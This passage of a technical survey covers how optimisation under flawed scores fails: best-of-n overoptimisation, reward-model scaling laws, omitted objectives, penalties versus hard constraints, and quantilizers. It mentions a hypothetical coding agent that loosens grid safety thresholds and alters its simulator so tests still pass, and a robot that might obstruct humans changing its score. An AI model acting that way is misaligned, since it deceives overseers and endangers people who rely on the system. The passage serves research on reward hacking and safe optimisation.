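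To correct for scoring errors, Rohatgi and colleagues let the program sometimes erase its latest step, with a probability that depends on the scores. If the scores of finished sequences are correct, errors in the intermediate scores no longer distort the long-run result. The guarantee covers sampling finished sequences in the right proportions, not finding the one with the highest score. Rohatgi and colleagues also show that beam search can fail even with an exact scorer. For instance, a score that gives the average result of all continuations can rank a safe but mediocre beginning above one with a rare excellent ending.

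### Keeping a varied beam

Joo and Klabjan propose *maximin search*, which changes only the rule for choosing which partial solutions to keep. Ordinary beam search keeps the m candidates with the highest total score. Maximin search chooses the set of m candidates that maximises

total score − B√(sum of similarities)

The sum covers every ordered pair in the set, including each candidate paired with itself. Similarity ranges from 0 to 1 and comes from comparing the scorer's internal representations of the candidates. The square root of the sum is m for m identical candidates and √m for m completely dissimilar ones, so a varied set has a smaller penalty.

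Suppose two nearly identical candidates score 0.90 and 0.89, and an unrelated third scores 0.80. Ordinary beam search with a width of 2 keeps the first two. With B = 0.2, that pair has a value of 1.79 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.39. The first and third together have a value of 1.70 − 0.2 × √2, or about 1.42, so maximin search keeps them instead.

The penalty has a precise justification if similar candidates have similar scoring errors. Joo and Klabjan treat the error as a smooth function of the scorer's internal representation, and B limits how large that function can be and how rapidly it can vary. The penalty then equals the largest possible total error for the chosen set, so the rule picks the set with the best guaranteed total. B is unknown in practice, so the program estimates it from how much the scores vary within each partial solution. Joo and Klabjan acknowledge that this estimate is a heuristic,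 so the guarantee may not hold in their experiments.

Maximin search was tested on GSM8K, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and the 2024 and 2025 exams of AIME, a difficult competition with 30 questions a year. The tests used two small language models, one step scorer, and budgets of 16 and 64 partial solutions. Maximin search was best or joint best in 14 of the 16 combinations of test set, model and budget, and it added almost no running time.

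They claim average improvements of 17–35% over ordinary step-level beam search. These are relative gains, and they depend heavily on AIME, where the models answered few questions correctly. In one case, accuracy rose from 4.4% to 8.9%, a relative gain of about 100% from eight correct answers instead of four in 90 attempts. The claimed range also does not match the published table, where the relative gains averaged over the four problem sets run from 3% to 28%, depending on the language model and budget. The average gain over all 16 combinations is about two percentage points. The largest gain on the 500 MATH problems was from 72.4% to 76.8%.

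Another experiment added random noise to the scores on 100 MATH problems. At a moderate noise level, ordinary beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4%. The paper gives two noise-free accuracies for ordinary beam search, 76% and 71%, so the exact figures are doubtful. The noise was also independent across candidates, while the argument for maximin search concerns errors that similar candidates share.

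A varied beam keeps only a few similar candidates, so it helps when the overrated ones resemble one another. It may not help when very different candidates share the feature that the scorer overrates. For example, solutions that stop after one or two steps can take different approaches to a problem, and a scorer that overrates short solutions could fill even a varied beam with them. Even if a correct solution stays in the beam until the end, the program still has to choose it from the finished solutions, usually with the same scorer.

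## Best-of-n selection: searching without neighbours

Best-of-n is also a search method, which generates n complete outputs and returns the one with the highest score. The model generates each output independently rather than by altering an earlier one, so there is no neighbourhood and no local optimum to get stuck on. The search can still miss the best option, but only if the model doesn't happen to produce it.

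If a model produces an option with probability p, the chance that at least one of n draws contains it is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for random restarts in eight queens. The formula applies to both an excellent answer and an *exploit*, an output whose score is far above its intended value. The table shows this chance for an exploit with p = 0.001.

| Candidates n | Chance of drawing the exploit | log n − (n − 1)/n |
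|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.40 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.91 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 8.21 |

If the exploit outscores everything else, the program returns it whenever it appears among the candidates. A designer who reads 100 ordinary outputs has a 90% chance of missing it, but a program that draws 1,000 candidates per request will return it for most requests.

### How far selection moves the output

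The last column of the table gives an upper limit on how much best-of-n can change what the model outputs. The usual measure of this change is the *KL divergence*, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable best-of-n makes an output, averaged over the outputs it returns. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

The formula follows from ranking outputs by score. Let u be the share of the model's outputs that score lower than a given one. For an ordinary output, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, u has density n·u^(n−1), which is highest near 1. The divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) for the best of n, or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

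This is exact if every output is very improbable. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that it is otherwise an upper bound, and gives a tighter estimate for when single outputs have substantial probability. Generating ten times as many candidates adds only about 2.3 nats to the divergence. Best-of-n also cannot return anything that the original model would never write, but this is weak protection because a language model gives almost every possible text some probability.

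### Five outputs and two flawed scores

In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) works through a case with five possible outputs. This single-author preprint includes no experiments on language models, so the example shows what can happen but not how often.

| Output | Probability | Intended value | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
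| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Without selection, the average intended value is 0.3085. For best-of-n, if F is the total probability of an output and all lower-scoring outputs, then all n draws fall at or below that output with probability F^n. Subtracting F^n for the next output down gives the probability that best-of-n returns the higher of the two. With score A, for example, best-of-n returns c with probability 0.96^n − 0.80^n. The table gives the average intended values, weighted by these probabilities.

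| n | Score A | Value with A | Score B | Value with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.751 | 0.309 |
| 2 | 0.474 | 0.477 | 0.847 | 0.179 |
| 4 | 0.648 | 0.624 | 0.892 | 0.051 |
| 8 | 0.776 | 0.680 | 0.900 | 0.003 |
| 64 | 0.933 | 0.354 | 0.900 | 0.000 |
| 1,024 | 1.000 | 0.102 | 0.900 | 0.000 |

Score A ranks a, b and c correctly, and these make up 96% of what the model writes, so a few extra candidates mostly replace a with something better. The value peaks at n = 8, where the program returns c 55% of the time. At larger n, the program increasingly returns d and then e instead of c, and the value falls towards 0.10.

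Score B has its large error on the most common output, a. Two draws include output a 75% of the time, so the value already falls at n = 2. A designer could find this error by looking at a handful of outputs, whereas output e appears only once in 200 draws.

### Why distance does not measure danger

A small move away from the original model can do more harm than a larger one, although engineers often keep an optimised model close to the original to reduce risk. In the five-output example, best-of-8 with score A moves the distribution by 1.11 nats and more than doubles the value. Selecting with score B destroys all the value with a smaller move, which cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, for any number of candidates because output a already had a probability of one half.

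Wahi gives an even simpler counterexample. A model produces three worthless outputs equally often. The second scores 1 and the others score 0, so the score overestimates their value by 1/3 on average. Changing the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 moves the distribution by 0.280 nats and cuts the overestimate to 0.15. Changing them instead to 0.333, 0.400 and 0.267 moves it by only 0.013 nats but raises the overestimate to 0.40. Because the intended value is always zero, the example concerns only the size of the overestimate.

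Distance does limit how much error selection can add. If the score minus the value always lies within a range of width M, shifting the output distribution by d nats changes the average error by at most M√(d/2). This is because moving a given amount of probability between outputs changes the average error by at most M times that amount, and by Pinsker's inequality the amount moved is at most √(d/2).

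With score B, the errors range from −0.05 to 0.90, so M is 0.95 and the ceiling at 0.69 nats is 0.56. The average error rises by 0.46, from 0.44 to 0.90. For best-of-8 with score A, the ceiling is about 0.75 and the average error rises by only 0.10. If a designer knows only n, the ceiling stops being informative at 20 candidates. The divergence bound then exceeds 2 nats, which puts the ceiling above M, and the average error can never change by more than M.

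### The overoptimisation curve in reward models

The rise and fall under score A resembles a curve that researchers had already measured in language models. Their scores came from a *reward model*, a network that learns from people's choices to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of collecting human judgements by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They generated 100,000 comparisons with it and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of them. Then they selected outputs with a proxy and graded the selected outputs with the gold model.

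For best-of-n, the gain in gold score followed

gain = d(α − βd)

where d is now the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that value, which means four times the divergence. Because divergence grows with the logarithm of n, the decline can be very slow. If a curve peaked at 100 candidates, the formula would put the return to the starting level at about five million.

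Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of any size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from selection, probably because its outputs were already better. Its gold score still peaked at almost the same divergence.

The fall also means that the proxies' errors were not just independent normal noise, which makes extra search less rewarding but not harmful.

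Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network itself until its ordinary outputs score higher, so no selection is needed afterwards. The learned policy's gold score followed d(α − β log d), and the policy moved much further from the original model than best-of-n did, both before the score peaked and as it declined. A network can drift in ways unrelated to the score, which adds divergence without any gain.

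Best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but it reached a higher peak gold score. Gao and colleagues conclude that divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. Penalising divergence during training worked much like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

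They found no clean rule for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted divergence, the achievable gain grows as

√min(log M, K)

Either quantity can limit the gain. Even with a perfect score, the gain cannot exceed σ√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of the outputs' values. However large K is, M comparisons contain only enough information for a gain of about √(log M). Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises that limit by only 41%. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation. This good fit is the main reason to trust the theory, because it treats the values of different responses as independent and those of real responses are not.

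### How many times the curve can turn

A designer who expects a single peak can increase n until the value starts to fall. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, present a theorem that would justify this. It says that for any bounded intended value, the curve either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. That leaves four possible shapes:

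- The value rises throughout.
- It rises and then falls, as with score A.
- It falls throughout, as with score B.
- It falls and then rises.

According to the theorem, how value changes with score at the two ends of the ranking determines which shape the curve takes. If value increases with score among the lowest-scoring outputs but decreases among the highest-scoring ones, the curve rises and then falls.

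The theorem is too broad. Suppose that, in order of score, the bottom half of the outputs are worthless, the next 40% are good, the next 9.9% are worthless and the top 0.1% are good. The chance that best-of-n returns a good output is then

1 − 0.5^n + 0.9^n − 0.999^n

The best-of-n curve turns twice, rising from 40% for a single draw to 61% at n = 3, falling to 5% at n = 45, then climbing to 63% at n = 1,000. The proof wrongly applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a weaker statement, that the best-of-n curve has no more turns than the curve of average value against score rank. If that second curve has a single peak, so does the best-of-n curve, and stopping at the first decline is safe.

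Khalaf and colleagues also offer a procedure for choosing n, called HedgeTune. It needs a sample of outputs with both measured scores and intended values, which might come from a better but more expensive judge. The program converts the scores to ranks u and solves for the n at which one more candidate stops helping:

∫ v(u)(1 + n log u)u^(n−1) du = 0

Here v(u) is the average value at rank u, and the integral runs from 0 to 1. The program then rounds n to a whole number. In the example with two turns, this equation has one solution near the bottom of the dip and another near the peak, so a user should plot the whole curve before trusting the answer.

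The same procedure can tune *soft best-of-n*, which picks each candidate with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 the score has no effect, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the score misleading for only the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, well-tuned soft selection achieved around 10% more value than ordinary best-of-n.

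### Errors in the top tail

Whether very large n is harmful depends on how often extreme scoring errors occur. Suppose half of a model's outputs are good (value 1) and half are bad (value 0), and each output's score is its value plus a random error. The table gives the share of good outputs among those with a given score, for three standard error distributions with a scale of 1.

| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Cauchy errors |
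|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 71% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 60% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 73% | 53% |

A good output needs an error of 19 to score 20, and a bad one needs an error of 20. With normal errors, an error of 19 is about 300 million times as likely as one of 20, so the output is almost certainly good. Cauchy errors have a *heavy tail*, in which huge errors are not much rarer than large ones. An error of 19 is only 1.1 times as likely as one of 20, so the score barely helps distinguish a good output from a bad one. As n grows, the winner's score rises. The chance that the winner is good keeps rising with normal errors, levels off with Laplace errors, and ends up no better than a random pick's with Cauchy errors.

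*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved a related result for training with a penalty on KL divergence. If the errors in the reward have light tails, loosening the penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high value. If they have heavy tails, some policies reach arbitrarily high scores with no more value than the original model. Existing reward models appeared to have light-tailed errors, but Kwa and colleagues warn that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed ones, since heavy tails are common in the real world.

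Normally distributed errors can also make best-of-n fail if they are larger for bad outputs. Gui and colleagues show that the highest scores can then belong mostly to bad outputs, making selection with a large n worse than a random pick. In one simulation where this kind of error reduced the quality of the selected outputs, the score still ranked pairs of outputs correctly 83% of the time. High accuracy over all pairs does not rule out this problem, because best-of-n depends heavily on the top of the ranking. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of outputs by score 47% of the time.

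They looked for such failures in public data covering 13 reward models and five sets of problems with checkable answers, with 32 responses per problem. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and problem set, the highest-scoring eighth of responses was correct at least as often as the average response. The other six were all on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems. One model's accuracy there peaked with two candidates and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at 32. For three others, including one with 340 billion parameters, selecting among any number of candidates lowered accuracy, by between 7.6 and 17.1 points at 32 candidates.

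Gui and colleagues then used half of each data set to choose a limit on n and the other half to test it. The limit raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points in the six bad combinations and 0.85 points over all 65. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a limit would help almost as well as their measure of the top eighth. Both measures require known correct answers, and a method that used only the spread of the scores predicted poorly. Results from a pool of 32 responses also may not hold for larger searches, because a defect confined to the top 0.1% of outputs has little effect until n approaches 1,000.

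### Choosing a robot's next move

Best-of-n can also select actions. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a network that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. The network generated up to 75 short sequences of movements at a time. A physics simulator served as the verifier, predicting the result of each sequence and scoring it for safety and progress. The robot carried out the highest-scoring sequence, and then the process repeated.

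The researchers introduced errors into the verifier, either by shifting the predicted positions of objects by about 10 centimetres or by making the simulated arm respond too strongly or too weakly. They then scored the chosen movements again in a simulator without these errors. When the robot had to place a red apple and the verifier misjudged positions, increasing the number of candidates from 5 to 50 raised the verifier's score for the chosen movements but lowered their score in the error-free simulator.

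That was one task. Over all 60 tasks and three kinds of error, more candidates still helped slightly:

| | Tasks completed safely | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| 75 candidates, verifier with errors | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| 75 candidates, verifier without errors | 49.8% | 4.5% |

The verifier's errors removed about half of the gain in safe completion and four fifths of the reduction in violations. The clearest reversals come from groups of tasks that Khattar and colleagues picked after seeing the results. On difficult tasks near simulated human hands, when the verifier's simulated arm responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% at 30 candidates to 70% at 75. The drop reappeared when they increased the runs per task from 10 to 18. But the verifier's score also fell over this range, so this is not a clear case of the score rising while actual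 performance got worse.

They also tested a rule that first rejects every movement the verifier predicts to be unsafe. With errors in object positions, the rule chose an unsafe movement 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75, because a larger pool contains more dangerous movements that look safe. Some of the increase may also arise because the count leaves out decisions in which no candidate looked safe, and there were 268 of these with 5 candidates.

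Soft best-of-n raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm responded too weakly, and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it responded too strongly. Both results are slightly above the 49.8% that ordinary best-of-n achieved with an error-free verifier. The difference could be chance, since each figure comes from 600 runs. Alternatively, even the error-free score may be an imperfect guide, because it covers only the next five control steps and a good next move can lead to a bad position later. Quantilizers, which choose at random from a top-ranked share of the options, also avoid relying on the single highest score.

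## A budget with something left out of the score

A score can accurately measure everything it includes and still mislead a search if it leaves out something people want. A company that ranks videos can easily count clicks but can hardly measure its users' well-being, so it may leave well-being out. The omission does the most damage when the scored and unscored things depend on the same limited resource, such as users' attention, because a search can then keep raising the score by taking that resource away from whatever the score omits.

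Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model this with a human who gives a robot a score to maximise. They assume that:

- The human cares about several attributes of the world, and the intended value rises whenever any one of them rises.
- Resources are limited. Once they are all in use, the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
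- The measured score rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one.
- The robot changes the world gradually, and its score eventually reaches the maximum or gets arbitrarily close to it.

The last assumption rules out search errors, so the robot never gets stuck at a local optimum.

### Ten units to divide

Suppose there are 10 units of a resource to divide between two attributes, a and b, so that a + b = 10. The intended value is ln a + ln b, and the measured score is ln a. Because of the logarithms, each extra unit of an attribute adds less than the one before.

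| a | b | Measured score | Intended value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.08 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 2.30 | −4.61 |

If the robot starts at a = 2, the score and the value both rise until a = 5. The value then falls, returns to its starting level by a = 8, and drops without limit as b approaches zero. Between the last two rows, the score rises by 0.01 while the value falls by 4.6.

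Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could lower one of them and use the freed resource to raise its score. This isn't necessarily bad, because the scored attributes might be worth more than the omitted ones.

Their main theorem identifies when using an incomplete score is bad. The condition is that pushing any attribute far enough in either direction makes the state either impossible or worse than any given level of value. In the budget, for instance, the value is at least 2.77 only while a lies between 2 and 8. Under this condition, every incomplete score eventually leads to a value below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, at least one incomplete score does not have this effect.

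Diminishing returns usually make the condition hold. If the intended value were instead a + b, and b could be negative, the robot could move resources from b to a forever and the total would stay at 10.

The theorem describes where the process ends, and the damage along the way can be modest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give an example in which a platform's value is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four may add up to at most 100. Suppose the platform starts with levels of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. A score that counts only advertising revenue and engagement quality is highest when those two are at 7.07 and the other two are at 0, for a total of 14.1. The total is 20 when all four are at 5, so the robot may pass through a much better state before reaching one slightly worse than where it started.

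### A floor under the omitted attribute

A designer who can measure b might set a floor for it. The score still rises with every unit taken from b, so the robot always finishes with b exactly at the floor. With a floor of 1, the final value is 2.20, which is worse than at the start. A floor of 2 gives 2.77, the same as at the start, and a floor of 5 gives 3.22, the best possible. With a floor of 8, the robot cannot move.

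The floor therefore determines the outcome, but the designer does not have to set it precisely, because any value between 2 and 8 improves on the starting point. The minimum length in the translation experiments was such a floor, and the exact search returned a cluster of translations just above it.

### Fixing attributes and changing the score

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove results for three remedies, which a budget with three attributes can illustrate. The attributes a, b and c sum to 10, and the intended value is ln a + ln b + ln c. The starting division of 1, 2 and 7 has a value of 2.64. The best division gives each attribute 3.33 and has a value of 3.61.

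The first remedy forbids the robot to change any attribute that the score omits. If the score is ln a + ln c and b stays at 2, the robot moves to a = 4, b = 2 and c = 4, which has a value of 3.47. Because b is fixed, every gain in score is an equal gain in value. But somebody has to make the robot leave alone a large and partly unknown set of attributes. With only two attributes and no spare resources, the rule also prevents any improvement.

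In the second remedy, the human looks at the world at regular intervals and changes the score or switches the robot off. If the robot might sacrifice a huge amount of b for a tiny gain in a, this achieves nothing, and the best guarantee comes from switching it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only as far as its gains require. If the human then scores the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, the gain in value per unit of resource, small increases in the score are sure to raise the value.

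In the two-attribute budget, the sensitivities are 1/a and 1/b, which start at 0.5 and 0.125. The human should score a until a = 5, where both sensitivities are 0.2. If the robot moves four units between inspections, it overshoots to a = 6, where the value is 3.18. If it moves seven, it reaches a = 9, where the value is 2.20. The guarantee holds only if the robot moves slowly relative to how often the human inspects.

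The process can also stop early. If the score can include only one of the three attributes, the human includes a, but the robot may take the resource from b. When the attributes reach 1.5, 1.5 and 7, a and b are equally sensitive and the guarantee no longer holds, though the value is only 2.76.

Combining the remedies solves this. The human scores only the most and least sensitive attributes, holds the rest fixed, and then chooses a new pair in the same way. The division goes from 1, 2, 7 to 4, 2, 4, then to 3, 3, 4, and approaches 3.33 each. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges to the best state if returns do not increase. But the human has to know how much every attribute is currently worth, including those the score leaves out. They must also remain able to change the score, which the robot might obstruct.

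### Forbidding 111

In the three-bit example, score and value disagree only at 111, which scores 8 but is worth 1. A designer who knows this can forbid 111. The table shows where the steepest climber ends from each remaining start, with the intended value in brackets. In the last column, instead of forbidding 111, the designer deducts 3 points from its score, leaving 5.

| Start | One flip, 111 forbidden | Up to two flips, 111 forbidden | One flip, 3 points off 111 |
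|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 (5) | 011 (6) | 000 (5) |
| 001 | 011 (6) | 011 (6) | 011 (6) |
| 010 | 011 (6) | 011 (6) | 011 (6) |
| 100 | 000 (5) | 011 (6) | 000 (5) |
| 011 | 011 (6) | 011 (6) | 011 (6) |
| 101 | 101 (4) | 011 (6) | 011 (6) |
| 110 | 110 (4) | 011 (6) | 011 (6) |
| Average value | 5.14 | 6 | 5.71 |

With 111 forbidden, the two-flip climber always returns 011, the best string. Score and value now agree on every string the program can reach, and extra search is useful again.

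The ban also creates new local optima. The only uphill move from 101 or 110 led to 111, so the one-flip climber now gets stuck at either one, with a value of 4. A constraint can turn a score error into a search error, which is easier to fix because a restart or a wider neighbourhood may be enough.

The deduction avoids these traps because the climber can pass through 111 on its way from 101 or 110 to 011. This is harmless if 111 is only a candidate inside a computer, but not if visiting a configuration means taking an action in the world.

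### Penalties that a high score can buy off

A *hard constraint* makes an option unavailable whatever its score, while a *penalty* lowers the option's score but leaves it available. A penalty fails if the option still scores highest after the deduction. The string 111 scores 8 and the next best string scores 6, so deducting 1 point leaves 111 with the highest score, while deducting 3 puts it below the next best. A 3-point penalty could be too small for an exploit that scored higher, and designers seldom know how high an undiscovered exploit will score.

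In this budget, the result can depend sharply on the size of a penalty. Suppose the designer wants b to be at least 5 and deducts w points for every unit below that.

| Penalty w per missing unit | Final a | Final b | Intended value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 or more | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 0.15 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 3.10 |
| 0.12 | 8.33 | 1.67 | 2.63 |
| 0.10 or less | approaches 10 | approaches 0 | falls without limit |

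At a = 5, one more unit of a adds about 0.2 to the score, so a penalty of 0.2 is just enough to stop the robot there. If the score is later doubled to 2 ln a and the penalty stays at 0.2, the robot takes everything from b. A hard floor of 5 on b would work the same with either score.

Penalties and constraints can be equivalent in principle. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proves this for limits on how far the mix of perspectives in a language model's answers may stray from a target mix. For any tolerance above zero that is tight enough to affect the optimum, some penalty gives exactly the same optimum. Matching the target mix exactly generally requires an infinitely strong penalty. The budget behaves similarly if the penalty is the square of the shortfall, because a tiny shortfall is then barely penalized. With a penalty of (5 − b)², the robot stops at a = 5.10, slightly past the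 target. Using these equivalences requires finding the right penalty weight, which depends on the score.

Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, argues for training AI systems with absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts however much value they might produce. If a system calculates that mass murder would be for the best, it might be right, but it is far more likely that its goals are wrong. For illustration, suppose a forbidden act is best in one situation in a million, and a flawed score wrongly ranks it first in one situation in a thousand. Even if the score also recognises every true exception, it is right only about 0.1% of the time when it favours the act. A ban would therefore prevent about a thousand times as many mistakes as it causes.

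Designers can ban any particular failure after identifying it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that maintains software for an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on simulation tests. The agent could cut outages by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass.

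### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit the damage from exploits that nobody has identified. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her method, the *quantilizer*, which works like this:

1. Start with a *base distribution*, which gives each action a probability, for example the probability that a person would take it.
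2. Rank the actions by measured score.
3. Keep the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the base probability.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

With q = 1, this imitates the base. As q approaches zero, it becomes a search for the highest-scoring action the base could produce.

The safety guarantee takes two lines to derive. Let p(x) be the base probability of action x, and P(x) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The kept actions have a total base probability of q, so dividing by q makes their probabilities add up to 1, and no action can have

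P(x) > p(x)/q

Now let c(x) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying by c(x) and adding up over all the actions gives

average cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × average cost of the base

If one in 10,000 actions drawn from the base distribution causes a disaster, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% causes one at most once in 1,000 actions, and one that picks from the top 1% at most once in 100. A maximiser would cause a disaster every time if a disastrous action had the highest score. The quantilizer's bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are dangerous.

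Best-of-n obeys the same bound with q = 1/n, because the chance that an output appears among n draws is at most n times its base probability. The quantilizer does better within this bound because it gives the top-ranked actions as much probability as the bound permits. For Wahi's five outputs, with score A, best-of-8 had an average score of 0.776 and a value of 0.680. A quantilizer with q = 1/8 has a score of 0.842 and a value of 0.728.

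The next table covers other values of q. Score A overrates two rare outputs, and score B overrates the most common one.

| Fraction q | Limit on cost, relative to base | Value with A | Value with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.617 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.793 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.685 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 200 | 0.100 | 0 |

With score A, a moderate q works better than best-of-n did with any number of candidates. With score B, the quantilizer at q = 0.5 picks the worthless output every time. That output had a base probability of one half, so the bound allows its probability to double to 1. The guarantee holds but doesn't help here, because it only compares the quantilizer with the base. The base has to be safe enough that bad outputs would still be acceptably rare if they became 1/q times as likely.

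The margin shrinks quickly over a series of choices. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that makes ten separate choices can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10^10 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The ordinary bound still holds if each action does its own harm and the harms add up, but not if the harm comes from the combination. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

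A quantilizer suppresses good actions as well as bad ones. If the base takes a brilliant action once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it at most once in 10,000. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that quantilizers are not worth using as a safeguard for a similar reason, because it expects them to reduce performance significantly. It makes the same objection to *satisficers*, which take the first action whose score exceeds a threshold. How much performance such limits lose depends on the errors in the score. Maier and colleagues find that hard optimisation remains useful when extreme intended values are more common than extreme errors, and in that case a quantilizer gives up real gains.

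### Quantilizers in practice

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits the intended value into a scored part and a hidden part, much as the budget splits into ln a and ln b. If the hidden part can only lower the value, and lowers it by an average of k in human demonstrations, a quantilizer's average value is at least its average score minus k/q. No other method has a better guarantee in that setting. If the hidden part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

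Carey tested this on three simulated tasks, using networks that imitated only the highest-scoring human demonstrations. The first task was to drive a car out of a valley, and the score rewarded being far to the right. The second was to make a one-legged robot hop forward, and the score rewarded leaning forward. The third was video pinball with its normal score. A player can earn points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want.

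Networks trained to maximise the score exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than those networks. But the abstract's claim that quantilizers outperform the baselines is too strong, because one baseline was imitation of all the demonstrations, and only the hopping quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat it. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theory gave them a guarantee.

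A shortage of data may explain part of this. The top 1% of the 380 pinball games is about four games, compared with 38 of the 3,835 hopping demonstrations. The guarantee also applies to an exact quantilizer, which a network trained on a few examples only approximates. A reply in an undated comment thread on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

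### Limiting optimisation in general

*MONA* (2025) lists weaknesses in several of these methods. Restricting a system to safe actions does not suit general-purpose AI, a system's distance from a safe starting policy is unrelated to risk (as the best-of-n counterexamples also showed), and it is hard to decide what counts as "good enough" for a quantilizer. In its own method, training ignores outcomes beyond a short horizon and instead rewards steps that an overseer approves of after considering their later consequences. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, this can prevent language-model agents from learning multi-step exploits. The overseer would still have to catch an exploit that pays off in a single step, like moving from 011 to 111.

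Marklund and colleagues ask how much a fixed score must tell a very capable system about what people want before maximising it is safe. Their baseline is a policy that knows nothing about the world or about human preferences, such as an untrained network, which is useless but mostly harmless. They prove that a safe score needs at least

(1/p) × D

bits of information. Here p is the average chance that a capable system could bring about a given outcome, for whichever outcome is easiest to achieve. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. If a value of 0.5 counts as safe, maximising an arbitrary score yields about 0.001, and p is one in a billion, the bound is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte.

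Many training sets are larger than that, so these numbers would not make a safe score impossible. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe score might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Their conclusion that a safe score is out of reach depends on those estimates and on their assumption that the value of one outcome, or of one group of similar outcomes, gives no information about the value of the rest.

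They also prove that optimisation can beat the baseline when it is limited by a penalty for moving away from the baseline policies, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information a score may contain, some combination of score and optimisation strength beats the baseline, as long as some baseline policies are better than others. But the theorem lets the designer choose both, and a designer who already has a flawed score may find that no strength works. Wahi applied the same kind of penalty to the five outputs. As optimisation got stronger, the value with score A rose from 0.309 to about 0.666, then fell to 0.398. With score B, it fell from the start.

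## Chip layout: simulated annealing against a trained policy

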